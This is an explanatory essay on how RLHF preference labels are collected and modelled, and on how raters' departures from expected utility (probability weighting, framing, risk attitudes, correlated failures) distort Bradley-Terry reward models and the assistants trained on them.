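# Collecting human preference labels from raters who do not maximise expected utility

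## How preference labels are collected and what non-expected-utility preferences are

A preference label is a person's recorded judgement about one or more outputs of an AI system, which developers use as training data. Usually the judgement is that one answer is better than another. Developers of chat assistants collect many of these labels, train a second model (the reward model) to predict them, and then adjust the assistant until its answers score well with the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

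Raters, the people who supply the labels (also called annotators or labelers), make choices the way other people do. Psychologists and economists have studied how people choose for about seventy years, and their findings do not fit expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. People give a small chance of an extreme result more weight than its probability. They judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they answer differently when the wording changes. RLHF still relies on expected utility, because it gives each output one number and trains the model to maximise the average of those numbers. The harm from this mismatch depends on what the raters saw, what they were asked and how developers use the answers, and in some labelling tasks there is none.

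### One label, from prompt to reward

Choosing the better of two poems is a judgement with no answer key. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Nathan Lambert gives an example from February 2025, when he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem is in tidy rhyming couplets, and the other makes use of the goldfish's three-second memory.

The rater sees a prompt with two answers under it and picks the one they prefer. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a common format is a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Before training, developers commonly discard how strong the preference was and keep only which answer won.

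To turn wins into numbers they use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of choosing A over B is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two poems have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. When the rewards differ by 1, the poem with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and when they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Adding ten to every reward leaves these predictions unchanged because they depend only on the difference between the rewards.

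The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and an answer. Suppose the rater chose poem A over poem B. Training then penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice. If it had scored A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31. If it had scored A one point below B, the penalty is 1.31, and the training step raises A's score relative to B's by a larger amount. After training on many prompts (about 33,000 for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method later models followed), the reward model can score answers that no rater has read.

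In the last stage the assistant writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximises is

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a statistical measure of how far the assistant's answers have drifted (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) and β sets how much drift costs. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what raters like, and an assistant that trains too hard against it ends up with answers that score well without being good.

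Maximising average reward assumes that people are indifferent to risk. An assistant whose answers are worth 3 half the time and 1 the other half gets the same average reward as one whose answers are always worth 2. Some people would prefer one of these assistants to the other, but the objective does not account for that preference.

### Where people still do the labelling

Much of this work no longer involves people. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the outputs in place of a human rater. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for example by running the code or comparing a maths answer with the correct one. Much of the change is due to price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent.

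Developers still use human labels. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a paper whose first two authors work at Anthropic, write that human feedback "continues to play a central role in post-training", alongside synthetic data that developers generate from written specifications. Lambert also finds that AI feedback has not completely replaced human data, and cites NVIDIA's documented use of both. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) goes further, stating that most providers depend heavily on RLHF. These claims come from informed people, but they are not audited counts. The same paper notes that there is little transparency, and Lambert says that nobody outside the companies knows the proportions of human and AI feedback in the latest models.

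Human labels are also used to check AI judges for bias, whatever their share of the data. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reports that many systems keep some human supervision because AI judges are biased and overconfident. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats an AI judge as biased whenever its probability of preferring one answer differs from the human probability. Human labels are therefore unbiased by definition. If raters systematically overreact to a small chance of error, an AI judge that corrects the overreaction counts as biased, while one that reproduces it does not. Lambert's rule of thumb that human data is noisy but low in bias needs the same caution.

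### Expected utility and the independence axiom

In decision theory a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Someone who follows expected utility gives each outcome a utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and takes the lottery with the largest sum:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Expected utility weights each outcome's utility by its unadjusted probability, so raising an outcome's probability from 99% to 100% counts as much as raising it from 10% to 11%.

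Expected utility theory assumes the independence axiom, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. If Ann prefers A to B, she must also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is. The argument for the axiom is that if the coin lands on C, her choice made no difference, and if it doesn't, she gets A or B, and she prefers A. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy independence and a few milder conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. In Lambert's view, this theorem justifies compressing preferences into a single reward function. He adds that its assumptions don't fit actual raters well, since their preferences drift and depend on how the screen displays the options.

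Both novices and experienced people violate the independence axiom in experiments. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers at a workshop two problems whose payoffs depended on how far the Dow Jones index would move by the next day's close.

| Option | Below 30 points | 30 to 35 points | Above 35 points | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem I, safe | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
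| Problem I, risky | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Problem II, safe | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Problem II, risky | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

Within each problem, the two options pay the same if the index moves by less than 30 points, so by independence that column is irrelevant. Without that column, the two problems are identical. Yet 53% of the managers took the safe option in the first and the risky one in the second. In Problem I, taking the risky option means giving up certainty, which seems to have extra value.

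### Rank-dependent utility and prospect theory

One explanation is probability weighting, that people treat probabilities non-linearly. In rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, a chooser still adds up weighted utilities, but an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on its rank among the possible outcomes. Sort the outcomes from best to worst. The weight of an outcome is then

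w(chance of doing at least this well) − w(chance of doing strictly better)

where w is a rising curve from 0 to 1. If w(p) = p, the weights are the probabilities and expected utility comes back. For gains, Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g), with g = 0.61

The weighting function turns a probability of 5% into a weight of about 13%, 50% into 42%, and 95% into 79%. In a lottery with a 5% chance of an excellent result, a 90% chance of an ordinary one and a 5% chance of a poor one, all of them gains, the weights are roughly 0.13, 0.66 and 0.21. The two extreme results have a tenth of the probability but get about a third of the weight, and the poor result gets more weight than the excellent one although both are equally likely.

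Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed prospect theory to replace expected utility as a description of how people decide under risk. In this theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, rather than final states, and losses count more. The first version transformed each probability separately, which could lead a chooser to prefer a plainly worse lottery. The 1992 version instead uses rank-dependent weights, with one weighting curve for gains and a slightly less curved one (exponent 0.69) for losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. In the raw answers, the typical participant required a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

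The common-ratio problem is a pair of choices that shows how the probability-weighting curve affects decisions. If utility is linear in money, any violation of expected utility must come from the weighting.

| Option | Average payoff | Value with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| $5 for sure | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 80% chance of $7 | 5.60 | 4.25 |
| 25% chance of $5 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| 20% chance of $7 | 1.40 | 1.83 |

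The sure $5 beats the 80% chance of $7. Divide both probabilities by four and the $7 wins. No utility function can reproduce this under expected utility. Set the utility of nothing to zero: the first choice then means that u(5) is greater than 0.8 × u(7), and dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × u(5) greater than 0.2 × u(7), so whoever takes the $5 in the first pair has to take it in the second. With the weighting curve, a person takes the $7 in the first pair only if $5 is worth less than 61% as much to them as $7, and in the second pair if it is worth less than 90% as much. At 5/7, or 71%, linear utility lands in between. (So does the slightly curved value function that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, at 74%.)

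The general pattern of risk attitudes is well supported, but the exact value of 0.61 is much less so. It is the median of estimates for 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat $25. For each lottery, a computer offered them a series of sure amounts to accept or refuse. The point at which they switched gave the certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person values exactly as much as the lottery. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full pattern that the theory predicts: risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk aversion for likely gains and unlikely losses.

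Tversky and Kahneman vouch for the formula only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Below 5%, they say, people may greatly overweight a chance or ignore it altogether. The formula is therefore a guess for many of the failures that AI developers worry about most, because those failures are far rarer than 5%.

### Where risk enters a labelling task

The goldfish comparison contains no lottery. Both poems are on the screen in full, and a rater who has read and understood them chooses between two sure things. Since w(1) = 1, probability weighting drops out of the calculation, and a rater with the most contorted attitude to risk gives the same label as an expected-utility maximiser with the same taste in poems. (The reference point does not drop out so neatly. A rater may well judge the second poem as a gain or a loss against the first.)

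Probabilities get into labelling by four routes.

1. The behaviour on show is random. A project might ask raters to compare two versions of a coding agent, one of which finishes more tasks but wrecks the user's files in one run out of twenty. That is a choice between lotteries. Wrecked files are a loss, and the curve for losses turns a 5% chance into a weight of about 11%, which can be enough to decide the label.

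2. The rater is unsure whether a response is correct. Take a cautious answer to a tax question, worth 5, and a bolder one, worth 7 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. A rater who gives the bold answer an 80% chance picks the cautious one, as in the table above. Suppose now that both answers help only if the user's situation is of an unusual kind, which the rater puts at 25%. The same rater switches to the bold answer, and the reward model receives opposite labels for what looks like the same trade-off. Nobody has written these probabilities down, so they sit in the rater's head, where familiarity matters too: Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people often prefer to bet on events in their own area of competence over a chance event of matched probability. Beyond correctness there is the question of how the advice will turn out. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave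 a thumbs-up more often than the baseline to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgements or actions.

3. The deployed model samples its outputs. A rater judges one fixed text, but the finished assistant draws each answer at random from many, so the user gets a lottery even where the rater saw none. This leaves the label alone. It matters afterwards, when training trades a rare bad answer against many slightly better ones at the rate set by the average.

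4. The rater's pay is uncertain. If a bonus depends on one randomly drawn answer, or on agreement with a hidden check, the rater faces a lottery over money on top of whatever is in the two responses, and may start answering with an eye to the bonus.

### A stable preference, an effect of the question, or a slip

Preference labels that contradict each other are not always a sign of irrationality. The contradictions can have three different causes, which people often confuse.

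A rater may have stable preferences that do not fit expected utility. Someone who always takes the sure $5 in one choice and the 20% chance of $7 in another isn't confused. They would make the same choices tomorrow and might defend them. Anyone who fits these answers with a model that allows for probability weighting can learn a lot from them.

The question itself may also have produced the rater's answer, and in the extreme case the rater had no preference before being asked. Describing the same options as losses instead of gains can reverse a choice, and no probability weighting curve can explain the reversal, because the outcomes and probabilities have not changed. Tversky and Kahneman attribute it to a separate phase called framing, in which people form a picture of the problem before they evaluate the options, and they concede that no formal theory of framing exists.

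The third possibility is random error, which is common. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six of their lotteries in a later session, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55, even though the participants were paid graduate students and the experimenters took special care over data quality. But random error cannot fully explain the money managers' answers. If they had been expected-utility maximisers who made errors at the same rate in both problems, they would have switched in each direction equally often. Instead, 53% switched from safe to risky, and the published percentages imply that only about 8% switched from risky to safe.

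The Bradley-Terry model treats every inconsistency as random error with a logistic distribution, so the effects of framing or distorted probabilities enter the rewards as differences in answer quality. Outsiders can seldom check how much this happens. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no statistics on agreement between raters. Even those statistics would not show the size of the problem, since two raters can disagree because their tastes differ, or agree because the same layout misled them both.

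The difference matters in practice because the usual remedy for bad labels is to buy more of them, which works against slips because they average out, but not against errors that raters share. If ten thousand raters all treat a 5% risk of a loss as 11%, the trade-off estimated from their labels will be very precise but still wrong.

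## Deciding what the reward number has to mean

A reward model might score three answers to a medical question at 0, 1 and 2. The developer has to decide what those scores measure before writing any questions for raters, because that determines how the developer can use them.

Suppose three answers get reward scores of 0, 1 and 2. The scores may give only the order, with the third answer best and the first worst. They may also give strength of preference, which is how much better one sure outcome is than another. In that case, the third answer is better than the second by as much as the second is better than the first. Or they may be risk utilities, the numbers that explain a person's choices between lotteries under expected utility. In that case, the person values the second answer exactly as much as a fair coin flip between the first and third.

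| Target | Decision it supports | Changes to the scores that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Picking the best of several finished answers to one prompt | Any stretching that keeps the order |
| Strength of preference | Trading a sure gain on one prompt against a sure loss on another | One positive multiplier for all prompts, plus a constant for each prompt |
| Risk utility | Choosing between assistants whose answers vary | The same, but starting from a scale that may be different |

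### How far order goes

A developer who samples sixteen answers and shows the user the one with the highest reward uses only the order of the rewards. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, a paper on decisions under risk, accept that order is sufficient when the only aim is to rank alternatives. Order would even be enough for training if the assistant could learn to give the best answer to every prompt, because that assistant would have the highest average reward under every reward function that keeps the order. For developers who need only the order, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proposes training reward models for order consistency, as a more flexible alternative to Bradley-Terry.

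Real assistants fall short of that ideal because they have limited capacity and the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how much they can change. Improving on one prompt can therefore mean getting worse on another. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed 100 held-out comparisons through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. The loss measures fit to the labels, so this doesn't prove that the answers themselves got worse, but it does show that training sacrifices fit on some prompts to improve it on others.

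Order gives no guidance on those trades. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one assistant removes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while its rival improves spelling and style on two others. The rival wins two comparisons out of three. If the medical fix is worth 100 and each polish 0.2, the rival is much the worse assistant. (They also prove that no training method can always find the best assistant from order alone.)

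### Average reward is expected utility over answers

An assistant gives each answer with some probability, so choosing an assistant means choosing a lottery. Let q(x) be the share of uses in which prompt x arrives, and π(y|x) the probability that the assistant then gives answer y. The chance of ending up with that prompt and that answer is q(x) × π(y|x), and the average reward is

Σₓ Σᵧ q(x) π(y|x) r(x, y)

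This is the expected utility formula, with prompt-answer pairs as the outcomes and r as the utility. Training that maximises it therefore treats r as a risk utility, whether or not the developer intended this.

The spacing between rewards can change which assistant scores higher, even when the ranking of the answers stays the same. For example, one assistant might always give a decent answer, while another gives an excellent answer half the time and a bad one the other half. If excellent, decent and bad answers earn rewards of 3, 2 and 0, the first assistant has the higher average reward, 2 compared with 1.5. If they earn 3, 1 and 0, the first assistant's average falls to 1 and the second assistant scores higher.

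Whitfill and Slocum show that average reward can represent a person's preferences over assistants if and only if those preferences satisfy four conditions: the person can compare any two assistants, the comparisons never run in a circle, small changes in probability never cause a jump in preference, and the independence axiom holds. They get this result by noticing that the problem has the same form as an older one in decision theory. Prompts correspond to unknown states of the world, and the assistant corresponds to an action whose result depends on the state.

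In this setting, independence means that the comparison between two assistants on one group of prompts cannot depend on what both of them do elsewhere. Raters who weight probabilities break this condition. Suppose a quarter of all prompts are tax questions. On these, a cautious assistant gives answers worth 5, and a bold one gives answers worth 7 with 80% probability and 0 otherwise. On all other prompts, both assistants give answers worth 0. As in the common-ratio problem, a rater with the weighting curve from the previous section prefers the cautious assistant when judging a single tax question. When judging the assistants as a whole, the same rater sees a 25% chance of 5 against a 20% chance of 7, and prefers the bold one. No reward function can reproduce both judgements, so a developer who wants to follow this rater must first decide whether to use the judgement of single answers or of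 whole assistants.

### Where Bradley-Terry gets its scale

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, the Bradley-Terry objective needs no absolute reward labels and only asks the reward model to rank pairs correctly. That undersells what the training does. Even when the reward model already ranks a pair correctly, widening the gap from 1 to 3 cuts the penalty from 0.31 to 0.05. Training keeps adjusting the gap until the predicted choice frequency matches the labels. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap gives

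r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of the time that raters choose A. If raters choose A 95% of the time, the gap is ln 19, or about 2.94.

This formula doesn't account for how much the difference between two answers matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare an answer that corrects an obvious spelling mistake with one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. If raters prefer each improvement 95% of the time, both get a reward gap of 2.94. The less important improvement can even get the larger gap. If 99% of raters notice a typo but only 70% catch a wrong dose, the gap is 4.60 for the typo and 0.85 for the dose, so fixing the typo earns more than five times as much reward.

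The gap directly affects the trained assistant. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), ideal training with the drift penalty makes the assistant give each answer with a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). With β = 1, a gap of 2.94 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 19. If the starting assistant gives dangerous advice one time in five, and makes the typo equally often, training reduces both to about 1.3%, using the same amount of permitted drift on each.

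*ResponseRank* (2025) contains the best defence of the standard method. The larger the difference in value between two answers, the closer the choice probability comes to 0 or 1, so a reward model that predicts choices well learns strength of preference implicitly. This is correct under one condition. Suppose raters perceive the value of each answer with some random error, of typical size s, and choose the answer that looks better. With errors of the right statistical shape, the Bradley-Terry gap equals

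(strength of preference) / s

If s is the same in every comparison, the gaps are proportional to strength of preference and the method works. But s varies because a typo is easier to spot than a wrong dose, so the method treats ease of judgement as importance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry follows from a more general model only under specific assumptions about how the rewards are distributed.

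Repeated labels wouldn't fix this, and Whitfill and Slocum note that a typical dataset has only one comparison for each pair of answers. The reward model therefore has to infer the 95% from similar pairs. The missing 5% may also come from people with different tastes, in which case the gap measures how widely people agree. Rawat notes that pooling labels from many people produces a score that depends on how the developer sampled and combined them, not a neutral "human preference".

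Whitfill and Slocum also asked raters how much they would pay for each improvement, and found that the amounts cluster more tightly around the centre than they would in a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence against Bradley-Terry, and much weaker than the argument from the typo and the wrong dose. Bradley-Terry assumes logistic errors within a comparison, but nothing about how the size of improvements varies across a dataset.

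The missing zero point is harmless. We can't tell from comparisons between answers to the same prompt whether all of those answers are good or bad. In Rawat's example, the inferred rewards are too low by 0.76 in one situation and too high by 0.10 in another, yet every predicted choice stays the same. Such shifts don't affect comparisons of assistants by average reward either, because no assistant can choose which prompts it gets. But those comparisons do need a common unit across prompts, which Bradley-Terry doesn't supply.

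### Why strength of preference may differ from risk utility

Even a perfect measure of strength of preference might be the wrong scale for an assistant whose answers vary. Dyer and Sarin use oranges to distinguish strength of preference from attitude to risk. In their example, someone is indifferent between three oranges for sure and a coin flip between eight oranges and none. The coin flip yields four on average, so the usual definition classes this person as risk averse. But perhaps going from none to three oranges is worth as much to them as going from three to eight. If so, three oranges are exactly halfway in value between none and eight, and the indifference comes entirely from a declining appetite for oranges.

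Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk neutral. They write v for strength of preference and u for risk utility, and compare the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between the best and worst outcomes with the amount halfway between them in value. If the certainty equivalent is lower, the person is relatively risk averse, and u bends downwards when plotted against v. Someone who values the two steps equally and would take two oranges for sure in place of the coin flip is relatively risk averse. If they would give up the coin flip only for three and a half, they are relatively risk prone, although they are still risk averse by the usual definition because three and a half is less than the expected four.

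Similarly, a rater might consider the step from a wrong answer to an adequate one as big as the step from adequate to excellent, but give up a sure adequate answer only for at least a 70% chance of an excellent one, with a wrong answer otherwise.

| | Wrong | Adequate | Excellent | Always adequate | 60% excellent, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
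| Risk utility | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The last two columns give the average reward of two assistants. A reward model trained on strength of preference scores the erratic assistant higher, although this rater would reject that assistant. Comparing finished answers will never reveal the problem, because it appears only when the rater chooses between lotteries.

Theorists disagree about whether the two scales should coincide. Dyer and Sarin report that the economist John Harsanyi thought they should, with a person's preferences between lotteries depending only on how strongly they feel about the outcomes. Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn rejected this because the axioms for strength of preference do not involve risk. Dyer and Sarin agree with them on the mathematics, since the two scales coincide only under an extra condition that the standard axioms of expected utility do not include.

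The rater in the table still maximises expected utility, so a reward of 0.7 for an adequate answer fully captures her caution. No choice of rewards will capture the preferences of a rater who weights probabilities, because she does not maximise expected utility.

### Copying a rater's attitude to risk, or correcting it

A developer who can measure how raters respond to risk must still decide whether the assistant should respond the same way. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, observes that the usual design of artificial agents rules that option out without discussion. Engineers write a function that measures how well the agent meets its goals and have the agent maximise the function's average, so the agent is neutral to risk in goal achievement itself.

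Thoma's main example is a rescue centre that can send its one team to either of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. If every life counts equally, a risk-neutral centre sends the team to the second accident, where it saves 1.5 people on average. It would still send the team there if the chance of saving three were 34%. Thoma expects that many people, given time to think, would save the one person for certain, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. She relies on intuition and surveyed nobody, but her intuition is easy to share when the chance is 34%.

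Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is a theory of rational choice that allows this caution. For a lottery with a good outcome of probability p and a bad outcome otherwise, the value is

u(bad) + R(p) × (u(good) − u(bad))

where R is a rising curve that belongs to the person, like their tastes. With R(p) = p², the 50% chance of saving three is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, less than the one certain rescue. The mathematics is that of rank-dependent utility, which Quiggin proposed as a description of behaviour. Buchak defends it as rational. Two people can agree on how good each outcome is and how likely, and still differ on how much a guaranteed minimum matters compared with a chance of something better. On this view an assistant that ignores the difference pursues the right ends by means that the person would refuse.

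People who want to correct the rater's preferences often defend the independence axiom with a money pump, a series of trades that she finds attractive one at a time but that together lose her money. Take the person from the previous section who prefers a sure $5 to an 80% chance of $7, but a 20% chance of $7 to a 25% chance of $5. She holds a ticket that pays $5 if a one-in-four draw succeeds. For ten cents, a dealer offers to change the prize to an 80% chance of $7. She accepts, because that gives her a 20% chance of $7 overall. If the draw succeeds, the dealer offers to swap the gamble for a sure $5, again for ten cents, and she accepts. She ends up with the $5 her original ticket would have paid, minus twenty cents. If the draw fails, she has lost the first ten cents.

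The best reply is that the pump works only on people who don't look ahead. If she foresees the second trade, she can refuse the first, or make the first and then stick to the gamble. Defenders of independence answer that she then either gives up a ticket she prefers or turns down a swap she wants at that moment. Turning down the swap seems a small problem for a trained assistant, since the developer fixes its behaviour before any draw takes place. It becomes a problem again if raters judge an agent's work step by step, because each label then reflects what the rater wants at that point.

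A better argument for correction is that an attitude to risk is hard to defend as part of what a person values if it changes when someone describes the same outcome as a loss. Buchak's theory allows for steady caution, but the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments were cautious about some gambles and not others, and the pattern reversed for losses.

Correcting inconsistent preferences isn't neutral either. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the abstract of a seminar talk, points out that expected utility theory rules out inconsistent attitudes to small and large stakes but doesn't determine which ones to adjust. The woman with the ticket becomes consistent if she switches either to the 80% chance of $7 in the first choice or to the 25% chance of $5 in the second. The first correction leads to a bolder assistant and the second to a more cautious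 one, so a developer who claims only to remove error is also choosing how much risk other people will bear.

When an assistant acts on behalf of one person, the stronger case is for keeping any caution that remains after rewording and reflection. Thoma suggests settings that let users choose their attitude to risk. If the developer doesn't know a user's attitude, she finds it attractive to adopt the most risk-averse reasonable one as a precaution.

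### A million uses

Thoma also gives an argument for risk neutrality that doesn't rely on the independence axiom. A designer who programs a rescue centre decides many cases at once. Over 100 separate rescues, always taking the sure option saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Refusing the gamble every time therefore looks unreasonable, even to someone who would refuse it in a single case.

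In her other example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing the two people in another car. Many drivers might stay in their lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200. There is about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes would kill more than 250.

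The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that fails in 1% of its uses. Over a million independent uses, the expected number of failures is 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 100, so the total will almost certainly lie between 9,700 and 10,300. The developer therefore faces little uncertainty about the total, but a rater who judges a single use sees a gamble. The loss curve from the previous section gives a 1% chance a weight of about 4%, though this is an extrapolation at so low a probability. An assistant that adopted this weight would sacrifice as much quality to prevent 10,000 failures as it should sacrifice to prevent 40,000.

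This favours linear weighting by the developer, and it also affects the choice of target. When the total is nearly certain, the developer needs to add up how much each failure matters, which is strength of preference. A risk utility measured on single answers would add caution about a gamble the developer doesn't face. Adding up the harms makes sense only if 10,000 failures are 10,000 times as bad as one.

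Unlike the designer, users don't always benefit from averaging. A programmer who runs a coding agent thousands of times does, but someone who asks once whether to stop taking a medicine does not. Thoma stresses that risk-averse users would not endorse the designer's choice, because it leaves their own odds unchanged and only makes the decision bolder. She thinks someone has to decide whether the agent acts for the user or for the designer, and that both options have serious drawbacks, because acting for the user almost certainly produces worse totals and acting for the designer produces choices that users would have rejected.

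The argument also needs the failures to be statistically independent, which Thoma assumes explicitly. Copies of an assistant share the same trained weights, and they may fail together when something unexpected happens, such as a new kind of attack or a change in the software they all use. If any two uses have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of failures in N uses with failure rate p is

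N p (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) ρ)

With a million uses and a failure rate of 1%, a small correlation is enough to turn the total back into a gamble.

| Correlation between uses | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 3,150 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 9,950 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 99,500 |

At a correlation of 0.01, the share of uses that fail has a standard deviation of about one percentage point whether there are a million uses or a billion, so adding uses doesn't make the share more predictable. The gamble comes from unpredictable causes that affect many uses at once. By contrast, if a known flaw affects a steady 1% of prompts, the developer can still count on about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

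In the last row of the table, the assistant has a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of a million. Its average reward is the same as that of an assistant whose failures are independent, because average reward adds up scores for single answers and is unaffected by whether they fail together. A developer who wants to avoid the million failures has to use something other than the reward, such as a limit on how many people depend on one model. Raters who judge one answer at a time have never said how much to give up for that protection, because that is a question about totals.

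## Choosing whether raters judge sure outcomes or risky ones

An action by a robot or software agent can have different results from one run to the next. A developer who wants a rater to label the action can show one recorded run, show several, or list the possible results and how often each occurs. The same rater can give different labels in each format, and the differences are large for rare accidents.

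### A collision once in a hundred trips

A delivery robot can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route goes well 99% of the time, which is worth 1 to the rater. The other 1% of the time, the robot hits a pedestrian, which is worth −5. On average, the fast route is worth 0.94.

Suppose the developer states these probabilities, and the rater weights them with the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted for gains. The collision is the worst outcome, so under rank-dependent utility it gets whatever weight the better outcome leaves over:

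1 − w(0.99) = 1 − 0.912 = 0.088

The rater therefore values the fast route at 0.912 × 1 + 0.088 × (−5), or about 0.47, so she would choose a slow route with a sure value of 0.5 instead.

A learner that assumes expected utility fits these choices without probability weighting. If the values of punctual and late arrivals are already known, it solves 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × v = 0.47 for the collision value v and gets about −52. Because the rater overweights the probability of a collision, the learner overestimates how bad the rater considers one. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, describe this error in robots that move among pedestrians, though so far only with simulated raters.

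If the developer had asked about riskier routes, the learner would have inferred a different number from the same rater, even though the rater still had −5 in mind.

| Chance of a collision | Weight the rater gives it | Rater's value for the route | Collision value the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.088 | 0.47 | −52 |
| 10% | 0.288 | −0.73 | −16 |
| 50% | 0.579 | −2.48 | −6 |

The planner, the software that chooses the robot's route, then uses the inferred value. If the alternative is a slow route worth 0.5 for sure, a planner that uses −5 takes the fast route whenever the collision risk is below 8.3%, while one that uses −52 takes it only below 0.94%. Using −52 also fails to reproduce the rater's caution. At a 10% risk, she would still prefer the fast route to a sure outcome worth −1, but the planner values that route at −4.3 and rejects it.

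The inferred value of −52 comes from using the gains curve far below 5%, where the curve is a guess. The loss curve gives a weight of about 0.04, which makes the inferred value about −28 before any loss aversion. The size of the error is uncertain, but under either curve the learner infers that the collision is several times worse than the rater thinks it is.

### One run, several runs or a stated probability

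A rater who watches one recorded trip has no probabilities to distort, but the developer can still misuse the label. Suppose raters compare single trips on the fast route with the slow route, which is worth 0.5. They choose the fast trip in the 99 cases out of 100 where nothing goes wrong, and the slow one when they see a collision. If the developer treats these labels as comparisons of the routes, the Bradley-Terry gap is ln 99, or about 4.6, in favour of the fast route. The gap would be the same even if a collision were worth −500, because the labels depend on how often collisions happen and not on how bad they are. The developer should therefore apply each label to the recorded outcome, never to the action that led to it.

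Raters also need to know whether to judge the result or the decision, because a reckless trip can still end well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) suspect in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people can judge either, and that training or the labelling screen can push them towards one. If the question doesn't make clear which to judge, the labels may be a mixture of both.

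Showing the rater several runs works badly when accidents are rare, though it seems more honest because the rater experiences the risk instead of reading about it. The fast route has a 1% collision rate, so a rater who watches 20 recordings of it has an 82% chance of seeing no collision. A rater who sees one collision has seen a rate of 5%, five times the true rate.

Psychologists have studied this format for two decades as "decisions from experience". Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, summarise the usual finding that people overweight rare outcomes when they read a description and underweight them when they learn from experience. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, choices differ between the two formats by an average of 13.3 percentage points when the probabilities are 5% or lower. The average is 18.7 points for choices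 between a safe and a risky option.

Most of that gap comes from samples that are too small. Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, removed this cause. In their experiment, 89 students in Rotterdam chose between urns of 20 balls, each ball marked with a sum of money. Half the students read what was in the urns. The rest drew every ball, one at a time without replacement, so they had seen the exact proportions before choosing. The experimenters had already measured each student's utility for money, with a method that works whether or not the student weights probabilities. They then offered a choice between a risky urn and the sure amount that an expected-utility maximiser with that utility would find equally good, so each choice showed whether the student gave the probability too much or too little weight.

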